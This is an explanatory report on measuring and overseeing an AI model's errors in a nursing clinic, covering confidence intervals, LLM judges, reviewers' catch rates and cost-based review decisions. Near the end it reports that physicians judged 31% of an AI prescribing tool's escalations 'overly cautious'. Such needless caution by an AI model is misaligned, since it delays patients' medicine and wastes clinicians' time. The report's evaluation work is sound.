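Even specialists need to discuss cases before they agree. When the graders worked alone, their agreement was sometimes as low as 0, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for the clear categories but only 0.58 when borderline ones were included. Two people at the clinic could therefore grade 30 answers separately, compare their decisions and write rules for the disputed cases before grading the rest.

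The result should show refusals as well as errors. A report on 200 questions might list 148 right answers, 24 correct refusals, 8 needless refusals and 20 wrong answers, 4 of them dangerous. Without the refusal counts, a reader could not tell whether a later version with 10 wrong answers was more accurate or just refused more often.

### How much a small test can show

Suppose a test finds two errors in 15 answers, as the newsroom test did for NotebookLM. The observed rate is 13%, but the true rate could be much lower or higher. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of independent answers and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

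[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For two errors in 15 answers, this gives a range of 4–38%. If the rate stayed at 13%, checking 150 answers would narrow the range to 9–20%, and checking 1,500 would narrow it to 12–15%.

The more common formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives −4% to 31% for the same 15 answers, although an error rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both formulas on simulated results with a known true rate. With 100 questions, the common formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

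The common formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a range of 0% to 0%. A simple alternative is the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible error rate at about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent answers tested. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 answers is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and finding none in 15 answers is compatible with a rate of nearly 20%.

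### Why repeated answers count for less

Suppose the clinic asks 60 questions five times each and finds no errors in the 300 answers. If the assistant gives essentially the same answer each time a question is repeated, the clinic has tested only 60 independent cases, and the true error rate could be as high as 5% (3/60) instead of 1% (3/300).

Repeated answers to the same question usually fall between identical and independent. If a share *r* of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions, then *k* answers to each of *n* questions give as much information as *n* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) independent answers. In the first round of the cancer guideline test, Vollmer and colleagues found that 71% of the variation in accuracy scores came from differences between questions. Each system's 150 answers, three to each of 50 questions, therefore gave no more information than about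 62 independent ones.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates how much repeated answers reduce the variance of a score when questions range evenly from very easy to very hard. A second answer to each question reduces the variance by a third, six answers reduce it by five ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance, so new questions help more than new answers to old ones. But new questions also need new reference answers, while repeats need only more grading.

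Related questions cause the same problem. In a reading test that Miller analysed, which asks many questions about each passage, allowing for the links between questions tripled the margin of error. The clinic should therefore avoid writing 20 questions about one dosing table. NotebookLM's 15 answers also covered only five questions, so even the range of 4% to 38% is probably too narrow.

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models with strategic games, intervals that accounted for repeated trials were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals. The clinic can avoid having to account for repeated trials by computing the Wilson interval from only the first answer to each question and using the other answers to measure consistency.

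It is also useful to know how consistently the assistant answers the same question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, a model's repeated answers to the same question tended to agree, so most of the variation was between questions. On logic questions, more of the variation was between answers to the same question. If the clinic's assistant is consistent, someone should examine the questions it keeps getting wrong. If its answers vary, asking each question twice and comparing the answers will reveal more of the errors.

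### When the test has too many hard questions

Adding hard questions helps the clinic find weaknesses, but it makes the overall measured error rate higher than the one nurses will experience. The clinic can correct this by weighting each kind of question by how often nurses ask it.

| Kind of question | Number in the test | Wrong answers | Share of nurses' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 120 | 3 (2.5%) | 85% |
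| No answer in the guideline | 30 | 6 (20%) | 10% |
| Mistaken premise | 25 | 5 (20%) | 3% |
| Similar records | 25 | 6 (24%) | 2% |

The assistant got 20 of the 200 test questions wrong, or 10%. Weighted by the shares in the last column, the error rate is 0.85 × 2.5% + 0.10 × 20% + 0.03 × 20% + 0.02 × 24%, or about 5.2%. Sorting a few hundred logged questions into the four kinds gives those shares.

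Most of the uncertainty in the weighted rate comes from the ordinary questions, because they have by far the largest weight. With three errors in 120, their true error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 7.1%. A clinic can therefore make the overall rate more precise by adding ordinary questions, though hard questions are better for finding new weaknesses.

### Using an LLM judge

An LLM judge can grade hundreds of answers in minutes, but the clinic first has to find out how often the judge is wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises comparing the judge's decisions with people's on a representative sample. Vollmer and colleagues' judge flagged hallucinations in 18.2% of answers and the surgeons in 16.5%, but these similar totals don't show whether they flagged the same answers.

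Showing a judge people's decisions can also make it more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked and explained the errors. The researchers tested it on the FaithBench summaries by giving it nine marked summaries each time and asking it about the tenth.

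| People's verdict | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted error | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |
| No error | 27 | 176 |

FaithJudge caught 81% of the summaries with unwanted errors and passed 87% of those without any error, for an average, or balanced accuracy, of 84%. Without the examples, the same model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached at most 68.8%. FaithJudge's decisions on questionable summaries were close to chance. Some of the human labels were also wrong, which may explain part of the disagreement between FaithJudge and the labels.

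The examples helped less on another dataset, where models answered questions from supplied passages. There, they raised balanced accuracy from 81.6% to 85.4%.

FaithJudge can catch small overstatements, such as a summary that called a chemical "carcinogenic" when the article said "reportedly carcinogenic". But it needs graded answers based on the same source, so a leaderboard that keeps adding articles has to keep grading new answers. A clinic with a fixed set of questions only has to grade a few answers to each question by hand once, and can then give them to the judge as examples whenever it repeats the test.

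### Correcting a judged rate

Suppose a judge flags 10% of 1,000 answers. The clinic has found that the judge flags 80% of wrong answers, which is its sensitivity, and passes 95% of right ones, which is its specificity. It therefore also flags 5% of right answers by mistake. The true error rate is then:

(share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate) = (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.067, or about 6.7%

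Of 1,000 answers, 67 are wrong, and the judge flags about 53 of them. It also flags about 47 of the 933 right answers, for a total of 100 flags. Nearly half of the flags are therefore false alarms, so the correction shows how many answers are wrong but not which ones.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimates from imperfect tests, such as those used in disease screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form, for a failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to the share of correct answers, so their sensitivity is the specificity in this example, and vice versa. Users of their free software therefore need to swap the two figures when entering them.

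Lee and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. Suppose the clinic's judge flagged 30 of 300 answers, and in the clinic's test of its accuracy it had flagged 40 of 50 wrong answers and 5 of 100 right ones. The corrected rate is again 6.7%, but the 95% interval runs from 0% to 14%. If people had instead graded 150 randomly chosen answers and found 10 wrong, the rate would be the same but the interval would be narrower, from 4% to 12%.

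Even an unlimited number of judged answers would narrow the judge's interval only to about 0% to 11%, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the false alarm rate. Finding 50 wrong answers to test the judge on would also take a lot of grading when only one answer in 15 is wrong. For a single measurement of a fairly accurate assistant, the clinic should probably grade by hand and save the judge for frequent retests.

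The correction is more useful when there is too much to grade by hand. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether 65,704 pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. But the labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on those.

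### When the correction misleads

An LLM judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measures this accuracy with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. When judging answers to biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 for one small model, Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 for another, Gemma 3.

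*J* is also the divisor in the correction. The clinic's example judge has a *J* of 0.75, so an error of one percentage point in its false alarm rate changes the result by little more than one point. With a *J* of 0.09, the same error would change it by around ten points. In one of Fiedler's biology comparisons, applying one model's calibration to both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The clinic should therefore remeasure its judge's accuracy after the assistant moves to a new model.

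A judge's accuracy on other material may not carry over to the clinic's answers either. FaithJudge flagged 13% of the error-free summaries in its test. If the clinic used that figure and the judge flagged only 10% of the assistant's answers, the corrected error rate would be negative. That would probably mean the clinic's answers are easier to judge than the test summaries, which were chosen for their difficulty.

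If a judge flags no errors, this alone is only weak evidence that an assistant is reliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in AI agents that handle transactions. The paper argues that a judged error rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also checked some of the answers. If human checks show that a judge catches 80% of errors, no flags in 300 independent answers suggests a true rate of at most about 1.3% (1%/0.8). If the judge catches only 20%, the limit rises to 5%.

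### Cues that reveal the version

Graders can sometimes tell which version of the assistant wrote an answer even when that information is hidden, as they could in the cancer guideline test. They may recognise it from the answer's length, layout or frequently used phrases.

The clinic can reduce the problem by mixing answers from both versions in random order and choosing graders who did not build the assistant. It should also ask the graders to guess which version produced each answer. If they guess right much more than half the time, the clinic should give more weight to checks that need no judgement, such as whether the dose matches the reference answer and whether a quoted sentence appears in the file. An LLM judge may respond to the same cues, so using one instead of human graders doesn't remove the risk.

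### Testing again after a change

A measured error rate applies only to the version the clinic tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that a new model, a revised prompt or an updated document collection can change a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code.

The provider may choose when the model changes. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-5.1 from custom GPTs in March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The move from custom GPTs to plugins is another reason to retest. After migration, the original GPT becomes read-only but keeps working until its retirement date, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, so until then the clinic can ask the original GPT and the plugin the same questions.

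In a small test, ordinary variation can also look like a change in the model. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider. However, models often give different answers to the same prompt, so chance could also explain a single failure.

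*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a fixed set of questions and a fresh one. The fixed set makes versions comparable, while the fresh set guards against instructions that the builder has adjusted, perhaps unintentionally, to suit the fixed questions. The paper also suggests a quick measure of change, the share of requests that get a different type of response, such as an abstention where the old version answered. If this happened for 14 of the clinic's 200 questions, the measure would be 7%, and someone should read those 14 responses first. The clinic still has to grade the answers, because the measure can't detect a dose that changed from right to wrong when both versions gave an answer.

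Miller recommends comparing the two versions question by question, which makes the test more sensitive. Suppose errors fall from 20 to 12 out of 200 after a change to the instructions. If the new version corrected nine answers and introduced one new error, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If it corrected 14 and introduced six, the figure would be about 12%, which is much weaker evidence of an improvement. Either way, the clinic should check the new errors before releasing the new version, because one of them could be a wrong dose.

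## Do human reviewers catch the errors that remain?

Human reviewers catch some errors but miss many. In one experiment, most physicians who had answered correctly on their own abandoned their answer when a citation seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. Having a person check every answer is therefore weak evidence of safety. The clinic needs to know the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that reviewers find before anyone uses them.

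The share of all answers that are wrong and get past the reviewer is *e* × (1 − *c*), where *e* is the error rate and *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. At the 5.2% error rate measured earlier, the clinic's assistant gives 52 wrong answers per 1,000. A reviewer who catches 90% of them would miss about 5, and one who catches 35% would miss about 34.

Review can fail at different points. O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey, in a literature review on consumers and AI advice described by Analysis Group (2026), distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (using it in a decision), which they say researchers often confuse. A nurse may doubt a dose but have no time to look it up, so a survey showing that users are sceptical doesn't show that they catch errors.

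### Physicians faced with wrong answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like the clinic's situation. The assistant searched skin disease guidelines and a textbook, then answered multiple-choice questions and showed the passages it had used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the assistant's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of the assistant's answers were wrong.

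With the assistant, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own errors and turned 23 right answers into wrong ones.

They did much worse when the assistant was wrong, which happened in 92 of the 736 decisions, as inferred from the published counts. The physicians had been right by themselves in 48 of these cases and stayed right in 31. They had been wrong in the other 44 and did not correct their answer in any of them. Their final answer was therefore right in 34% of the 92 cases, down from 52% before they saw the assistant's answer. Some may have rejected the assistant's answer but chosen a different wrong one, so they could have caught somewhat more than 34% of its errors.

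Nurses usually ask the clinic's assistant about things they don't know, so their situation is more like the 44 cases than the 48. They can catch an error only by checking the guideline, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the assistant's.

The physicians also rejected good advice. The assistant was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so they would have scored higher by accepting everything.

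Other researchers have planted errors in LLM output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

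Physicians given error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given recommendations with errors planted in three cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy in them fell by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. This only partly measures how often physicians caught the errors, because only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

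### Why errors get through

Reviewers who have seen an assistant give correct answers may trust its later wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

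All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much those suggestions contributed. It also used images, and a nurse can look up a dose more easily than a radiologist can interpret an unclear shadow. This matters because people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review also says that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

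There is little evidence for the common explanation that reviewers miss errors because the answers are fluently worded. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, some trainee family doctors in Germany described plausible, well-written answers as persuasive, but they also mentioned having few colleagues nearby to ask. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluency makes people accept wrong answers.

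Time pressure and the rarity of errors probably also affect how many errors reviewers catch, though none of these experiments varied either. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a busy nurse would spend on one answer. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, while a nurse who asks the clinic's assistant five questions a day would see a wrong answer about every four working days. Checking may come to seem pointless when errors are that rare, and reviewers could catch a smaller share of them in daily use than in the trials.

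Some errors are also hard for a reviewer to look up. A reviewer can search for the name of an invented trial, but a sentence that presents a senator's opinion as fact reads like a fair summary, and the reviewer can find the change only by comparing the sentence with the original.

### Do citations solve the problem?

Citations help reviewers catch errors only if they read them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and recorded how they used the references. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students clicked on only about 12% of them and moved the cursor over about 22%. The students' satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The study is small, and the students had little reason to worry about errors because the questions were general,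 such as why leaves change colour.

People report checking more than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American AI users, most of whom said they verify AI answers at least sometimes, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources. That could include people who check only one answer in 20. The researchers also showed 5,151 people answers with various source and confidence indicators. The indicators had a small effect on how accurate the answers seemed, but it disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured impressions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators helped anyone find an error.

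The physicians in the skin disease experiment had to judge the citations before giving a final answer, so their mistakes can't have come from leaving the citations unopened. The table shows how often a physician's final answer was right in cases where the physician and the assistant had disagreed and one of the two was right.

| Who was right at first | Physician thought a passage supported the assistant | Physician thought no passage did |
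|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The physician | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians resisted nearly every wrong answer when the passages seemed irrelevant, but when a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage on the right disease or drug can look like proof without containing the fact that matters.

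The 23 cases leave a wide margin of error, and the researchers didn't control which answers appeared supported. Physicians who were already unsure about a question may have been more willing both to see support and to switch. The experiment also had no group without citations, so it can't show that removing them would help.

Citations still give reviewers useful information. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions, and for 154 of these a majority saw support for the assistant's answer. The assistant was wrong on 11 of the 154 (7%) and on 13 of the other 38 (34%). A reviewer who rejected every answer without apparent support would have caught 13 of the 24 errors and missed 11, but would also have rejected 25 correct answers.

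Highlighting the relevant sentences doesn't remove the problem either, since the physicians' passages already had them highlighted. The earlier studies that Warren and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. People often ignore links but engage more with evidence that opens beside the answer. Checking the sources helped people decide when to rely on an answer, though some over-reliance remained. Highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

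None of these experiments tested whether exact quotations help reviewers catch more errors. Such quotations make invented sentences easy to expose, but a genuine sentence can still mislead. For example, the assistant might recommend 5 mg of ramipril for an 84-year-old and accurately quote "Start adults on 5 mg", when the next sentence makes an exception for patients over 80. The clinic could show nurses the whole paragraph and ask them to find the dose in it before they read the assistant's answer. Chanda and colleagues propose testing a similar design, in which users must make an explicit check before they change their own answer.

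### Failures in public

Public scandals show that people skip review or do it badly, but no one can calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many documents people prepared with AI without incident.

The best-known list is the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court cases, which had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, typically invented citations, and some where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed.

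The total keeps growing, but more slowly. The database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mainly to better models and tools, so it isn't evidence that people have become better at checking.

Many of these filings probably had no professional reviewer. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison, found that people without lawyers account for most of the American cases. According to Social Science Space, the AI model used was not identified in most incidents up to December 2025. It is also not known how many incidents involved uploaded documents.

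British counts differ because they cover different things. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October 28. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism count of at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026. That count includes undisclosed AI use as well as invented law.

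One of the 25 did involve an uploaded document. A police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a tear-jerking victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence. The judges condemned this way of preparing a statement, but the report doesn't say that Copilot invented any facts. In another case, a senior prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent. It apparently came from an AI answer during an internet search, according to the Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*

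A review can fail even after someone has pointed out the error. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose court filing contained invented quotations. When he learned of this, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct the filing's false claims about the cases. He headed his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 employees.

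Large consultancies have had similar failures. According to Hetzscholdt, Deloitte refunded A$97,587, the final instalment of its A$440,000 contract for an Australian government report. Hale (2026) reported in June that a major KPMG report on AI was full of AI hallucinations. Neither case is known to involve uploaded documents.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them, although anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

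### Where review works better

Specialists can be good at catching errors when they review answers in their own field. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical model from Google, in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The paper concludes that cardiologists overseeing the model usually catch its hallucinations, and that the combination leads to fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

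*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI that reads images of lung tissue. The AI's wrong advice misled pathologists in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. That is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show how often pathologists caught the AI's errors. The 12 observations would be 4% of its errors if it was wrong in 5% of all observations, but 40% if it was wrong in only 0.5%.

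Clinicians also seem careful with AI drafts of replies to patients. In hospital pilots, they used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Editing shows that someone read the draft, though many of the edits may have been to tone or length rather than facts.

Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1 and three of its six recommendations were wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The group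 received both aids, so the trial doesn't show whether one or both helped.

Such a warning is useful only if the models behind it can detect errors reliably. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models tried to tell 50 real references from 50 invalid ones and averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. The best of them, ERNIE, flagged all the invalid references but also 44 of the real ones. Users would soon learn to ignore warnings that were wrong so often. Comparing an answer with a supplied passage is a different task, and the clinic would have to measure how well a model does it.

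A second human reviewer helps less than they would if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. In the skin disease experiment, physicians who had been right at first resisted 31 of 48 wrong answers, or 65%. If two such reviewers worked independently, at least one would resist 1 − (17/48)², or 87%. But a persuasive passage is likely to mislead both of them. Using the table's separate rates for supported and unsupported errors lowers the combined figure to 79%, so about one error in five would get past both reviewers instead of one in eight. A second reviewer who checks the guideline without seeing the assistant's answer may do better, because the answer can't influence them.

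Checking a random sample of the clinic's answers after use helps estimate how many errors get past the nurses. One person can check 100 answers far more thoroughly than a nurse can check every answer during a shift. However, carefully checking one in ten answers will find only about 5 of every 52 errors, too late to prevent them.

The clinic can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It could mix 40 wrong answers into a larger set of right ones, all about imaginary patients, and ask nurses to handle the answers as they normally would. The errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, such as recommending the adult dose for an 84-year-old and citing a genuine source. If the nurses caught 26 of the 40, the catch rate would be 65%, with a Wilson interval of 50% to 78%. The clinic should also count how many right answers the nurses rejected, because a nurse who rejected every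 answer would have a perfect catch rate.

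## What should a measured error rate decide about deployment and oversight?

Organisations can use a measured error rate to help decide which questions an assistant may answer and who checks the answers. The decision also depends on how much harm an uncaught error does, how many errors reviewers catch and what the reviewers' time costs. An assistant that is wrong 4% of the time may be good enough for a staff newsletter but too dangerous for questions about medication doses.

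### When checking every answer is worth the cost

Let *e* be the error rate, *c* the catch rate, *H* the average harm from an uncaught error in dollars, and *r* the cost of reviewing one answer. Without review, the expected harm per answer is *e* × *H*. Review lowers this to *e* × (1 − *c*) × *H* but costs *r*, so it pays when:

*e* × *c* × *H* > *r*

Suppose the clinic belongs to a group whose nurses get 10,000 answers a month from the assistant. At an error rate of 4%, 400 answers are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors stop 320, and 80 get through. If each review costs $3 in staff time, reviewing every answer costs $30,000 a month. That is worth the money if *H*, the average cost of an error that gets through, is more than 3 / (0.04 × 0.8), or about $94.

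The clinic only needs to judge whether *H* is above or below $94. A wrong dose that leads to one extra appointment would probably put *H* above $94, but a wrong section number that sends a nurse to the next page would not.

If reviewers caught only 34% of errors, as in the skin disease experiment, 264 errors a month would get through and review would pay for itself only if *H* were above about $220. With *H* at $150, review would cost more than it saves under the formula, but the clinic may do better to improve the review than to drop it.

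The clinic can also apply the formula to each kind of question separately. In its test, the assistant was wrong on 2.5% of ordinary questions and 20% of questions the guideline did not answer. With the same reviewers, checking is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost more than $150 for ordinary questions, or more than about $19 for unanswerable ones. Nurses can't always tell whether the guideline answers their question, but an answer that cites no passage is a useful warning that it may not.

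### Cautious figures and current practice

A measured error rate of 4% might come from 8 errors in 200 answers, which gives a 95% interval of 2.0% to 7.7%. A measured catch rate of 80% might come from catching 32 of 40 planted errors, which gives a 95% interval of 65% to 90%. At the worse end of both intervals, about 270 errors a month would get through instead of 80. Both rates are unlikely to be that bad at once, but a clinic deciding whether to allow a risky use should know that its test hasn't ruled this out.

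Nurses who look up the guideline themselves also make mistakes. Suppose they spend $6 of their time per question and get 2% of the answers wrong. The table gives the expected cost per answer in time and harm, ignoring the small cost of running the assistant.

| Method | Answers wrong in the end | *H* = $50 | *H* = $500 | *H* = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse looks it up | 2% | $7.00 | $16.00 | $106 |
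| Assistant without review | 4% | $2.00 | $20.00 | $200 |
| Assistant with review | 0.8% | $3.40 | $7.00 | $43 |
| Assistant with review, cautious figures | 2.7% | $4.35 | $16.50 | $138 |

The assistant can answer without review when an error would cost $50. For questions where an error would cost $5,000, the reviewed assistant does better than the nurse on the measured figures but worse on the cautious ones. The clinic should therefore run a larger test before using the reviewed assistant for these questions.

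The 2% figure for nurses is invented, and the clinic would have to measure the real one the same way as the assistant's. Published comparisons have had mixed results, with AI doing better than lawyers on legal research and worse than physicians on hospital summaries.

### Where the average misleads

A rare disaster can account for most of the average harm from wrong answers without appearing in any test. Suppose 399 of the 400 wrong answers each month do $50 of harm and one does $2 million. The true average is about $5,050, so review is clearly worth its $3 cost. But a test of 200 answers has a 2% chance of including the $2 million error. The clinic would most likely set *H* at $50 and conclude that review isn't worth the cost. It should therefore estimate *H* from the harm a wrong answer could cause, as well as from the errors found in the test.

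An average also combines benefits and harms that fall on different people. The clinic saves nurses' time, while its patients receive the wrong doses and may not know that an assistant was involved. A patient who signs up for an AI service has at least chosen to take some of the risk.

The same mistake can also reach many people. A nurse who misreads a table usually harms one patient, while an assistant that misreads it may give every nurse the same wrong dose. The 80 errors that get through each month could be 80 different mistakes or one mistake repeated 80 times. The expected harm is equal, but a repeated mistake may injure many patients before anyone connects the cases. Reviewers may not catch it either, because they may all misread a misleading passage the same way. A repeated mistake is also easier to fix, since one correction stops all 80 errors.

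### Absolute limits and the demand for zero error

These problems are the main argument for setting some limits that apply whatever the error rate. If the worst outcome is death or permanent injury, the formula's result depends almost entirely on a guess about how often that outcome occurs and a disputed figure for how bad it is. A builder who wants to launch also has a reason to guess low. A fixed rule, such as never letting the assistant choose a drug for a pregnant patient, doesn't depend on either number.

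Utah has used such limits in its trials of AI prescribing. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions there, is not allowed to handle painkillers, injectables or ADHD drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The software for the state's acne trial can only select from treatment plans that people approved in advance, so it can't invent a drug or dose.

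No test can verify that an assistant meets a requirement of zero error, because even 3,000 answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate of 0.1%. People don't meet that standard either, and refusing or delaying the use of an assistant can also do harm. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle argues that patients who don't take their medicine account for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Pavelle has a product to sell, and his figures don't show how many deaths AI prescription renewals would prevent.

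An assistant can also be too cautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of Doctronic's trial, physicians judged 31% of the AI's escalations on clinical grounds to be "overly cautious". Each of these escalations delayed a patient's medicine and took a physician's time.

### Four levels of use

The clinic can use this to define a few levels of oversight and assign each kind of question to one. A single assistant may therefore work at several levels.

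| Level | Who checks | Clinic example | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised answers | Nobody before use; someone samples later | Which section covers cuff sizes? | Review costs more than the harm it prevents, even at the upper limit for *e*, and no plausible error is serious |
| Answers with checkable quotations | The nurse, by reading the quoted paragraph | Starting dose of ramipril | One passage settles the question, and nurses catch planted errors |
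| Drafts for a reviewer | A named person who knows the subject | A letter telling patients about a change of medicine | Errors are costly, but reviewed drafts do better than current practice |
| No use | Not applicable | Choosing a drug during pregnancy | An error could do irreversible harm, or nobody could catch it in time |

Nurses can check an answer against a quoted paragraph in seconds. But this level of oversight offers little protection if they ignore the paragraph, so the clinic should measure what share of wrong answers they catch when the paragraph is displayed beside each answer.

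To drop review for a kind of question, the clinic needs evidence that the error rate is below *r* / (*c* × *H*), where *r* is the cost of a review, *c* is the share of errors that review catches, and *H* is the cost of an error. If a review costs $3 and catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $500, the threshold is 0.75%. By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below this threshold takes about 400 independent answers without an error. If an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 0.075% and the test needs about 4,000 answers without an error, which is more than most clinics could grade. For the most serious questions, a permanent reviewer or a fixed limit is therefore more practical than a bigger test.

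Restoring review should need much less evidence than reducing it. The clinic should restore review when the provider replaces the model, when a new edition of the guideline arrives, or when patients start using an assistant tested only with nurses. A single dangerous error that got past the reviewers is also enough reason to pause that use of the assistant and find the cause, even if the overall error rate is unchanged.

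### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah's acne trial relaxes its checks in stages. Nolla Health, a digital health company, began the one-year pilot on October 5, 2026. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photographs of their face and answer questions, and the AI can prescribe topical treatments such as creams without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

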